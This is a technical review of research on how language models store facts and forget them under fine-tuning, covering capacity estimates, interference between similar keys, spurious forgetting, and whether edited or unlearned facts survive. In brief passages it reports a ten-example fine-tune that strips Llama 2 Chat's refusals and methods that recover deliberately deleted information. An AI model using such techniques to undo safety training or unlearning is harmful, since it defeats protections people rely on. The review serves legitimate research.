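Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people whose attributes were chosen at random. A birthplace from a list of 200 cities takes 7.6 bits to store, and all the attributes in one biography take about 47. They varied the number of people and the size of the model, and used each model's predictions to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

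When training repeated each fact 100 times, adding seven times as much useless text as biographies also cut what the model stored about the people to a twentieth. So the 2-bit figure describes what a model can store after thorough training on clean data, and a real model may use its weights less efficiently.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, using a different method. The researchers trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict a sequence only by memorizing it. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. As the researchers added sequences, the amount each model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.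 Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for memorization.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorized random labels. No single value seems to apply to all models, so an argument based on capacity should hold across the whole range of estimates.

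Suppose a developer teaches a model which country each of a million invented towns is in. There are about 195 countries, so storing each answer takes log<sub>2</sub> 195, or about 7.6 bits, and storing all million takes about 7.6 million bits. The table compares this with the capacity of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Capacity estimate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Share that a million towns would use |
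|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 1.2 billion bits | 0.6% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 encounters | 1 | 1.5 billion bits | 0.5% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 encounters | 2 | 3 billion bits | 0.25% |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 5.4 billion bits | 0.14% |

This counts only the answers, because the question supplies the town's name. Suppose the model also had to store which names occurred, and each name was a random code of eight hexadecimal digits. Recording which million of the 4.3 billion possible codes occurred would take about 13.5 more bits per town. The total would be 21 million bits, or 0.7% of the capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

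### What a contradiction costs in bits

A fact that contradicts the model takes more bits to specify than a new one. Morris and colleagues measure what a model has stored about an example by how much its predictions shorten a compressed copy of that example. An efficient code uses −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits for an answer with probability *p*. If we take the model before fine-tuning as the reference, the information it gains from learning an answer is

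$$\text{bits gained} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the model assigns equal probability to all 195 countries for a new town, learning the right one with near certainty takes 7.6 bits. For a city whose country the model already knows, a false country might start at a probability of 0.0001, and learning it takes 13.3 bits. These 13.3 bits are the training loss of 9.2 from the earlier false-capital example, converted from natural logarithms to base 2.

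The extra 5.7 bits make little difference to the total. A million such contradictions would take 13.3 million bits, or 0.44% of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. Even if every false answer started with a probability of one in a billion, they would take only 1% of it.

The higher figure is also the number of bits needed to describe the correction to someone who already has the original model. The corrected model itself may need no extra storage, since it stores one country in place of another. It needs more if the old answer remains alongside the false one, as often happened when Wu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 false facts, but storing two countries per city still takes only about 15 bits. This reasoning extends Morris and colleagues' measure to contradictions, which they did not study.

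### When a model really is full

Whether a model has room for new facts depends on how much of its capacity is still free, but these sums compare the facts with its total capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, provide the best evidence that a full model has to forget to learn. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, adding a penalty for any change in the models' predictions on text like their pretraining data. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, and the strength of the penalty determined which one got worse.

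Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less, as we would expect if limited capacity causes forgetting. When the penalty was strong, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish.

Many widely used small models were pretrained this heavily, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter according to Marek and colleagues. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could therefore have little spare capacity before fine-tuning starts. But Spanish takes up much more capacity than a list of towns. A million towns would use 63% of the 12-million-bit capacity of a 6-million-parameter model, but only 0.25% of the capacity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

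A model at full capacity would also need to discard only about as many bits as it gained. The 15-point drop that Kaplan and colleagues measured in Qwen 2.5-1.5B came from learning only 8,000 new facts. Even at 20 bits per fact, those facts would take up 160,000 bits, or about 0.005% of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. A lack of capacity can't explain a loss of that size unless each new fact displaces thousands of times as much information as it adds.

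### Invented towns and random identifiers

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of new facts independently of the names in them. They used one question for every fact, "Which country is X located in?", so the wording and type of answer stayed constant.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 invented facts, each placing a made-up location in a real country. They chose the countries at random, keeping them roughly balanced. In one set of facts, the locations were towns with city-like names. To create these names, the researchers split real place names into tokens, sorted the tokens by whether they came first, in the middle or last, and recombined them. For example, "Bergamo" and "Pasadena" produced "Bergadena". They discarded any name that belonged to a real place. In the other set, the locations had random identifiers such as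 "Loc_fcfb46ee".

The model learned every new fact in every run and stayed at least 90% accurate on the known facts in its training data. Its accuracy on held-out facts depended almost entirely on the type of name. With city-like names, the drop in accuracy grew from a few points to 39 points at a million facts. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points regardless of the number of facts.

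Limited capacity can't explain this difference, because a million identifiers take up at least as much room as a million town names, and the model had space for the identifiers. The result also rules out the simplest version of learned guessing, because the facts in both sets were equally unknown and the model trained on them in the same way.

In runs with a million facts, replacing the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels made little difference. The model lost 38 to 41 points with city-like names, whatever the answers were, and about 4 with identifiers.

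They then tested whether names that partly resemble city names do an intermediate amount of damage, by replacing one or two tokens in each city-like name with tokens from random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each kind of name and its representations of real cities (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). They also trained a linear probe to recognize cities from the model's activity. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on held-out facts after training on 10,000 new facts.

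| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more a set of names resembled real cities, the more the model forgot. The sets ranked in the same order of similarity at every layer except the earliest ones, and in two repeat measurements. The probe is weaker evidence because it worked reliably only in the last few layers and one of its two repeats showed no clear order.

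This series doesn't rule out a narrower version of the guessing explanation. All the identifiers begin with "Loc_", so a model could learn to give arbitrary countries to anything with that prefix and continue to treat real cities as before. Bergadena has no such prefix, so a model that learns to give arbitrary countries to unfamiliar towns might do the same for some familiar ones, more often the closer the resemblance. The blind guesses that Kang and colleagues observed when a question looked unfamiliar to a model could spread in this way. The wrong answers might distinguish the two explanations. A model that has learned to guess should pick a country more or less at random when it gets Milan wrong. If one fact has leaked into another, the model should tend to pick the countries of the invented towns that it represents most like Milan.

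### How the representations move

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked what happened inside the network to the names in the held-out questions. At a middle layer, they recorded the model's activity on the last token of each name, and measured how far it had turned from its original direction:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{before}}, h_{\text{after}})$$

The drift reached about 5% in the first epoch whether the new facts used identifiers or city-like names, probably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed near 5% with identifiers but rose to about 11% with 10,000 city-like names. It also stayed near 5% when the model was trained on city-like names with self-distillation, a method that greatly reduces forgetting.

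The held-out names moved relative to one another and, on average, away from the invented towns. Perhaps learning the new names displaced those nearby. This suggests that the damage is local, although the measurements can't show whether the movement caused the wrong answers or only accompanied them.

### A memory with overlapping keys

To explain why resemblance should matter, Kaplan and colleagues model the network's store of facts as an *associative memory*, a single matrix that turns a subject into an answer. As in ROME, each subject *x* has a key, *k*<sub>x</sub>. Each answer *y* has a vector *u*<sub>y</sub>, which the network uses to compute that answer's score. If *f*(*x*) is the stored answer for subject *x*, the memory is a sum with one term per fact:

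$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

Each term is an *outer product*, a matrix made from one column and one row. To answer a question about a subject, the network multiplies the matrix by the subject's key and compares the result with each answer's vector:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Real keys overlap, so a question about Milan retrieves Milan's own term plus a little of every fact whose subject has a similar key. It would retrieve only Milan's term if all the keys were at right angles to each other.

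Fine-tuning on a new fact changes this same matrix. The gradient of the loss on each answer's score is the one used in the earlier example of a false capital. The score depends on the matrix through *u*<sub>y</sub>*k*<sup>⊤</sup>, so a step of size η on new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^{\top}, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

Here ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them for this question before the step. The step adds an association between the new subject's key and the taught answer's vector minus ū. The change has rank one, like a ROME edit, but gradient descent lacks ROME's correction, which steers edits away from directions common in ordinary text.

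To find the effect on a different subject *h*, we multiply the change by that subject's key:

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Angle brackets stand for the dot product. The first factor depends on the answers and determines which scores rise and which fall. The second factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of that change reaches the other subject.

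An invented example shows what this means for Milan. Suppose the model gives Greece a probability of 0.01 as Bergadena's country and Italy 0.2, and that the scores for Milan put Italy ahead of Greece by 3. Suppose also that the answer vectors have length one and lie at right angles to each other, that the step size is 1, and that the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7. One step toward "Bergadena is in Greece" then has these effects on Milan:

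- The score for Greece rises by 0.99 × 0.7, or 0.69.
- The score for Italy falls by 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14.
- Italy's lead shrinks by 0.83, from 3 to 2.17.

An identifier whose key overlaps with Milan's by only 0.1 would reduce the lead by 0.12. Neither fact could make the model misplace Milan in a single step, but thousands of such facts might.

### When a stored fact gives way

The invented towns are in many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues divide the total effect into a systematic part, which stays limited however many facts the model learns, and a random part, which grows. The size of the random part depends on the accumulated overlap:

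$$S_h = \sum_{j} \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$$

Like the distance covered in a random walk, the typical disturbance grows with the square root of this sum. Four times as many facts double it, and so does twice the overlap. The model forgets a fact when the disturbance exceeds the fact's *margin* *m*<sub>h</sub>, the lead that its correct answer had over the runner-up before fine-tuning:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

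The function *g* falls as the ratio inside it rises, so facts with larger margins are safer. The number of dimensions, *d*, matters because answer vectors overlap less in a larger space, so each update affects other answers less.

The next table gives the chance that the disturbance exceeds the margin, assuming the disturbance is normally distributed. It continues the invented example, with a margin of 3, a step size of 1 and 1,600 dimensions.

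| Overlap with Milan | 10,000 new facts | 1,000,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4% | 43% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | 12% |

This reproduces the general pattern of the experiment, in which learning more facts did great damage only when the names overlapped with real ones. The equations also explain why forgetting levels off. As the probability the model assigns to Bergadena being in Greece approaches 1, ū approaches the vector for Greece and the updates shrink toward zero.

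The derivation makes strong simplifying assumptions: each new fact is learned in a single small step, each has its own answer, none of these answers belongs to a held-out fact, and the keys stay fixed. The town experiment violates both assumptions about answers, because its million towns and the held-out facts share fewer than 200 countries as answers. The measured drift shows that the keys also move. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the rule only to predict which conditions should cause more forgetting, not how much.

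### Testing the rule against the measurements

If small margins make facts vulnerable, a model should lose more of the facts it recalls less reliably. This held in Qwen 2.5-1.5B, where accuracy fell by about 21 points on held-out MaybeKnown facts and about 13 on HighlyKnown ones. Kaplan and colleagues found similar gaps in two larger models. But when Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S only on Unknown facts, it lost more than twice as many points after its early peak on HighlyKnown questions as on MaybeKnown ones. Its accuracy on the MaybeKnown questions may already have suffered before that peak. Even so, the margin can't be the only factor in which facts survive.

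The published similarities are a more serious problem for the rule. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities have an accumulated overlap of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45<sup>2</sup>, or about 200,000. The accumulated overlap for 10,000 city-like names is at most 10,000, even if every name overlaps perfectly. Under the rule, the identifiers should have done more damage, but the model lost about 4 points after training on them and 10.3 after training on the city-like names.

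A likely solution is that much of the 0.45 reflects something that all the keys have in common. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* works out what such a common part would do. Its model of memory gives each fact the key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is a direction that all facts share, *e*<sub>i</sub> is specific to one fact, and α is the strength of the shared part. When the model learns new facts, the internal state *h* of every old fact moves at a rate of approximately

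$$\dot{h}_{\text{old}} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, these errors agree, and they shift every old fact toward that region. If the new answers come from the whole range of old answers, the errors mostly cancel and the shared part does little harm.

Kaplan and colleagues balanced the countries in their training data, so the shared part of the keys should have had little effect, and only the overlap specific to city-like names should have mattered. If so, the identifiers' effective overlap with real cities is close to zero, and the rule again agrees with the experiment. This explanation combines two separate studies, and nobody has yet tested it by removing the shared part and recalculating the overlaps.

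### Harm to unrelated kinds of fact

PaLM 2-S got worse at naming the founder of an organization after training on questions such as where a place is located. Overlap between subjects does not easily explain this, since an organization's name should overlap little with a town's, and making "Texas" a more probable answer is unlikely to displace a founder's name. Gekhman and colleagues took this harm as evidence that the model had learned to guess. In their linear fit, Unknown facts did about 36% as much damage to the untrained relations as to the trained ones.

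The damage may also come from the part that the keys share. All the questions in the experiment were short requests for a name, so their keys probably had much in common. The training and test questions also had no answers in common, which is close to the condition under which all the old facts shift toward the new answers. Known training examples would shift them much less, because the model already predicts their answers and the errors are small. The damage should be smaller on untrained relations, where only the shared part acts, and the linear fit shows that it is.

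*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* provides some direct support from OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained open model. The researchers taught the model facts about invented people, or about real products whose makers it did not know. These facts were unrelated to the old facts the researchers tracked, and none of the new answers began with the same token as any old answer. The model still lost many old facts.

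The timing fits less well, because OLMo began losing old facts when it could recall almost none of the new ones, whereas PaLM 2-S got worse only as it fitted the Unknown examples. In the run with real products, OLMo's behavior was closer to that of PaLM 2-S, because it kept losing old facts even after it had learned every new one.

The "I don't know" experiment does not settle the question either. The late drop in accuracy disappeared after Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the Unknown examples, as we would expect if the original labels had taught the model to guess. But we would expect a similar result from interference. If all the unfamiliar subjects have the same answer, the model should start giving that answer for familiar subjects too, and so decline questions it could have answered instead of getting them wrong. PaLM 2-S declined some questions of this kind, and it declined slightly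 more questions overall with further training.

Zucchet and colleagues reproduced their language model's collapse in a simple network, which shows that interference alone can cause one. The network had 256 hidden neurons and learned to match 8,192 keys to 30 possible values. The keys were random vectors of only 64 dimensions, so thousands of them had to overlap. The training data contained no unfamiliar names or question formats from which the network could have learned when to guess.

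In a large language model, guessing and interference may be hard to separate. Dang and colleagues measured weakened attention to names. If this means that the name contributes less to the key, the keys for different people become more alike, and each new fact affects the others more. Ignoring the subject could then be a cause of interference as well as an alternative explanation for the damage.

### Should contradictions do more damage?

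Kaplan and colleagues taught their models only new facts, so applying their equations to contradicting facts is an inference. The equations suggest that contradictions should damage similar facts more than new facts do, for three reasons.

A contradictory example is about a subject the model already knows, and that subject's key is likely to lie among the keys of other known subjects. The probe gave real cities an average probability of 0.91 of being cities, compared with 0.71 for the invented ones, so a real city's key probably overlaps with its neighbors' keys at least as much as Bergadena's does.

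A contradiction also lowers the score of an answer that is correct for the neighbors. Suppose a developer teaches a model that Naples is in Greece, when the model gives Italy a probability of 0.95 and Greece almost none. With the same overlap of 0.7, one step raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.7 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.67. Italy's lead shrinks by 1.37, compared with 0.83 in the Bergadena example. The step would do less damage to the model's answers about French cities, because it lowers the score for France less. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts therefore test the subjects most at risk.

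Finally, the model needs more training steps to learn a fact that contradicts its pretrained knowledge, because the false answer starts out much less likely than the true one. Each additional step again affects what the model knows about neighboring facts.

The heavier losses that Clemente and colleagues observed in GPT-2 after contradictions fit this reasoning, but they could also come from differences in the subjects. In these equations, a subject's familiarity accounts for part of the harm whether or not the new statement contradicts anything. A new detail about Naples, such as the name of a recently opened restaurant, would use the same key as a false claim about which country the city is in. A fair test would teach one model new details about familiar cities and another model false answers about the same cities, with equally improbable answers in both sets. Similar losses would be explained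 by the cities' familiarity, while greater losses from the false answers would show that contradiction has an effect of its own.

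## Is the old knowledge erased or only out of reach?

If a model places Milan in Greece after fine-tuning, we know only that Greece now scores higher than Italy. Italy may rank far lower or still be a close second, and the model might answer correctly if the question were worded differently. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that identical training on the same new facts led to different recall, depending on which forms of question the model had practiced earlier. A developer may be able to restore access to a hidden fact with little effort, but would have to teach an erased one again. Someone trying to remove private or dangerous information has failed if it is only hidden.

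### Recall that returns with practice

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts that a model seemed to have forgotten were still stored. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about the same people, until it answered nearly all of them correctly. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

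The researchers saved copies of the model throughout this training. They then retrained each copy for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions didn't contain the test answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. A copy from the end of training scored 96%, although it had answered only about 20% correctly before the retraining. The comparison probably understates the recovery, because the researchers required a complete answer after the retraining but only a correct first token before it.

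Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They argue that the model keeps the facts but loses "task alignment", its ability to apply them to the task. The changes in the weights are consistent with this. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions.

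In a separate experiment on safety training, a model recovered its refusals with much less practice than half of the original questions. Ten examples that gave Llama 2 7B Chat a new, obedient identity cut its score on a test of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. But refusing is a single general behavior, so this doesn't show that ten examples could restore thousands of separate facts.

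### Recall that returns without practice

Old facts can also return while a model trains only on new ones, as they did in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. The researchers divided the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown or employer, into two halves. They then pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, taking the first group's answers from one half and the second group's from the other. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers came from the second group's half.

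Recall of the first group's facts fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93%, and later declined slowly to 75%. Recall of the second group's facts barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the first group's facts didn't collapse, and the model still recalled 94% of the old facts after 1,000 steps.

In a version of the transformer without feed-forward layers, recall of the first group of facts fell to 12%. But for 86% of the facts in that group, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its half. The model usually chose an answer from the wrong half, but it had kept most of the information needed to pick the right answer within the correct half.

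The researchers explain the collapse with the simplified memory described earlier, in which all keys share a common part. At first, the model's guesses about the new people are spread over both halves of the answers. All the right answers lie in one half, so learning them shifts every old fact toward that half. The model then picks answers from that half over answers from the other, although the old facts keep their positions relative to each other.

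The recovery depends on *normalization*, a step in every transformer layer that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less for the part that identifies the individual fact. Shrinking that part lowers the loss at first, because the model's individual guesses about new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift obscures them, so further training reduces the shift.

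The main equation gives the rate at which the size of the shift, *s*, changes during training:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}\right)}{\left(s^2+\sigma^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

Here α is the strength of the common part of the keys, *d* is the number of dimensions, and σ is the size of the individual part of a hidden state. The shared margin, γ̄<sub>sh</sub>, measures how strongly the shared direction favors the right answer over the model's current predictions. The individual margin, γ̄<sub>ind</sub>, measures the same for the individual parts. Both margins are averages over the new facts.

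The shift grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ is 1 and *s* is 2. Early in training, the shared margin might be 0.1 and the individual margin −0.5, so the bracket is 1.1. Later, the shared margin is about 0 because the shared direction can't pick out one answer within the right half. If the individual margin has risen to 0.5, the bracket is −1 and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the equation reduces to *ds/dt* = αγ̄<sub>sh</sub>. Nothing then reduces the shift, and in the simplified memory the old facts never return.

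The slow decline that follows comes from interference between individual facts with similar keys, and normalization doesn't reverse it. When the simplified memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

The mechanism may also explain why practice on some old facts helps a model recall others. Mixing 16 of the simplified memory's 128 old facts into its training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 during training from 17% to 50%, because the practice counteracted the common shift. Their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%, because practice on one fact does little to stop the slow erosion of another.

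### Removing one direction from each weight update

In the experiments with small transformers, the researchers had arranged the answers to cause a collapse. To look for hidden facts in a pretrained model, they used the two OLMo 2 1B runs mentioned earlier, one on invented people (250 of them here) and the other on the makers of real products. They tracked 422 old facts from CounterFact, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning.

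At several points during training, the researchers calculated how each weight matrix had changed from its original values. They subtracted the strongest single direction of that change, a rank-one matrix that made up about 15% of the change's squared size, and tested the model. They then restored the subtracted part and continued training.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled: as trained → direction removed | New facts recalled: as trained → direction removed |
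|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% → 77% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% → 70% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% → 88% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% → 79% | 100% → 66% |

By step 400, removing the strongest direction recovered about two thirds of the lost recall of the old facts in the run with invented people and three quarters in the run with products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on recall. The recovered facts must still have been in the weights, because the procedure added none.

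The model also recalled fewer of the new facts, so the procedure might only have returned it to an earlier stage of training. The researchers tested this by comparing the altered model with the model at the point in ordinary training when it also recalled 34% of the new products. The altered model recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for the model in ordinary training, so the procedure did more than reverse the training.

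The theory also explains why OLMo kept losing old facts in the run with real products. A product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as when a car's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction remained useful and training did not reverse the shift. A developer who saw recall stuck at 55% could easily have concluded that the missing facts were gone.

This is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but it comes from only one pretrained model, and the new answers were chosen to differ from the old ones. The theory predicts a slower and more lasting loss when old and new facts share answers, as they did in the experiment with invented towns. We therefore can't assume that removing one direction would restore the facts lost there.

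### When training replaces the answer itself

None of these experiments taught the model new answers that contradicted the old facts. If a developer teaches a model that Milan is in Greece, the new answer directly contradicts the original one. The original answer can still survive, as it often did when Wu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 false answers. Even if the model never generates the true answer, it may still store it. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, showed that even a model nobody has tried to change can store an answer that it almost never generates.

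In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) deleted facts from GPT-J with methods such as ROME, then looked for traces of them. When they translated the hidden states at intermediate layers into words, they found the deleted answer among 20 candidates 38% of the time. Rephrasing the question and sampling 20 answers recovered it 29% of the time. Extending the deletion to the intermediate layers cut the success rate of the hidden-state method to 2.4%, but they found no good defense against rephrasing. Allowing 20 candidates makes the test lenient for questions with few plausible answers, but not for those with many, such as a request for a phone number.

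Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had been through unlearning and fine-tuned them on some of the removed facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. Their results also suggest that facts from pretraining are harder to remove than facts from later fine-tuning. If so, contradicting something a model has just memorized, as Clemente and colleagues did with GPT-2, may erase more than contradicting pretrained knowledge would.

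More recently, researchers have tried to recover facts that an edit replaced with false ones. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets some of the weights in an edited layer to zero. They trained it to restore the original answers for one set of CounterFact edits, then applied it to edits of other facts. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the mask zeroed 10% of the layer's weights. The model then preferred the original answer to the false one in 82% of the new cases, up from almost none. Its top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77% of cases.

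Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress facts without overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the false answer was about 35 times its normal contribution to a true one. Later attention layers picked up this signal, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. Suppression could also explain why edits often fail to change related facts.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered original answers without changing any weights. They placed 16 artificial input vectors in front of the question and trained them to bring back the original answers to one set of edited facts. On other edited facts, the vectors restored the unedited model's top prediction about 80% of the time, averaged over three models and five editing methods. A prefix of ordinary text tokens did so 49% of the time.

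The same vectors raised average recall in unedited models from 36% to 55%, so they partly make facts easier to retrieve in general. But 16 vectors trained on different facts can't contain hundreds of unseen answers, so those answers must come from the model. The vectors seem to work partly by changing the subject's key so that it triggers the edit less strongly. In models edited with MEMIT, they reduced the edit's measured contribution by 64–87%. The reduction was similar for facts they failed to recover, however, so it can't be the full explanation.

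These results may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. ROME changes only one matrix in one layer, so the original answer could survive in many other parts of the network. Training all the weights on a contradiction could alter those parts too. Sutradhar and Roger found that in models trained on synthetic documents, an internal signal marking a claim as false nearly vanished for the implanted claim. This hints at a deeper change but doesn't show that the original answer is gone.

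### Do false facts fade?

If the original answer survives, later training on other subjects might bring it back. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) tested this, mainly in GPT-2 XL. Wen and Zhang replaced 50 facts the model knew with false ones, then fine-tuned it on unrelated material. With most editing methods, the model lost the false facts faster than the pretrained facts that had not been edited, whose recall stayed near 80%. A high probability after editing did not make the false answers last, since ROME, one of the editing methods, had given them an average probability above 99%.

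However, the original answers rarely returned. For example, the unedited model completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", and an edit changed this to "Apple". After two epochs of fine-tuning on web text, the top three answers were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Google". Wen and Zhang take this pattern as a sign that ROME erases the original fact, which conflicts with Holmov and colleagues' conclusion. But Wen and Zhang had removed any text that mentioned the true answer, so the fine-tuning could strengthen "Intel" but not "Microsoft". The model may also still store an answer that doesn't appear in its top three.

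How fast an edit fades may also have little to do with whether it is false. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the last few of the model's 48 layers, far from the edited one, the false facts lasted as well as the pretrained facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning all the weights removed many more edits than LoRA did. An edit stored in one layer, true or false, is probably easier to disturb than a fact learned from many documents.

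False facts that a model learns through ordinary training can last longer. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained Qwen models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then for another 2,048 steps on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of answers giving a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals corrected the models' direct answers but didn't always repair the knowledge behind them. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a fixed rule picks a capital from eight cards, using the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in training. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that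 had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction.

The game rarely picked the false capital either, so the models weren't still answering from the falsehood. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. In a second experiment, which added false statements to the true ones, the corrected models still scored 82.7%. A model can therefore have lasting damage even when it answers direct questions correctly, just as it can retain knowledge despite answering wrongly, although the severe case comes from only three runs.

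### Is there a pull back toward pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) argues that pretrained models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to keep the distribution they learned in pretraining. The more deeply developers align them, the faster they return to that distribution when fine-tuned to reverse the alignment. The argument, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains it, is that pretraining data vastly outweighs alignment data and so influences the model's behavior much more.

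This theory is about alignment, and the evidence doesn't clearly support extending it to facts. If any later training tended to restore old answers, GPT-2 XL should have returned to "Microsoft", and Qwen's false capitals should have faded. But the theory predicts a fast return only under training that works against the earlier change, which for facts would mean training on the true answer again. The argument from quantity may also fail for an obscure fact, because the pretraining data might have included it only a few times, while fine-tuning repeated the false version a thousand times.

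None of these studies measured whether a model relearns a fact faster because it once knew it. Researchers could teach the same false answers to two models, only one of which had known the true ones, and then train both on the true answers. If the model that had known them learned faster, that would show that some of its original knowledge had survived. It is also unknown whether models forget false facts faster than true ones. To test this fairly, researchers could teach a model true and false statements that it initially considered equally probable, repeating each equally often, then train it on unrelated text and compare how many of each it kept.

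## How far can the damage be reduced?

The right remedy depends on whether the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. A developer who fine-tunes a model to follow instructions may care only about the form of its answers, and any new facts in the training data are there by accident. Early stopping, filtering and "I don't know" labels all suit that case. A developer who is updating a model's knowledge needs a different method, because these limit the damage by preventing the model from learning the new facts.

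### Training without learning the new facts

Kaplan and colleagues left the new facts in the training data but froze parts of Qwen 2.5-1.5B to see whether it could learn the question format without storing the answers. Half of the training facts were known and half were new. The researchers trained the three matrices in each feed-forward layer both together and in parts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered |
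|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Two of the three feed-forward matrices | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| The third feed-forward matrix | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with new facts left out of the data | – | 95.8% |

The model trained only in its attention layers still answered 94.6% of the known training questions, so it had learned the format. In general, the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost, whichever weights the researchers trained. Training only the attention layers offers no protection beyond limiting how many new facts the model learns. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training the whole attention block caused forgetting again, and the models kept the old facts only when the researchers trained a single type of matrix within it. A developer who tries this should therefore measure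 how many new facts the model has learned and not rely on the choice of layers.

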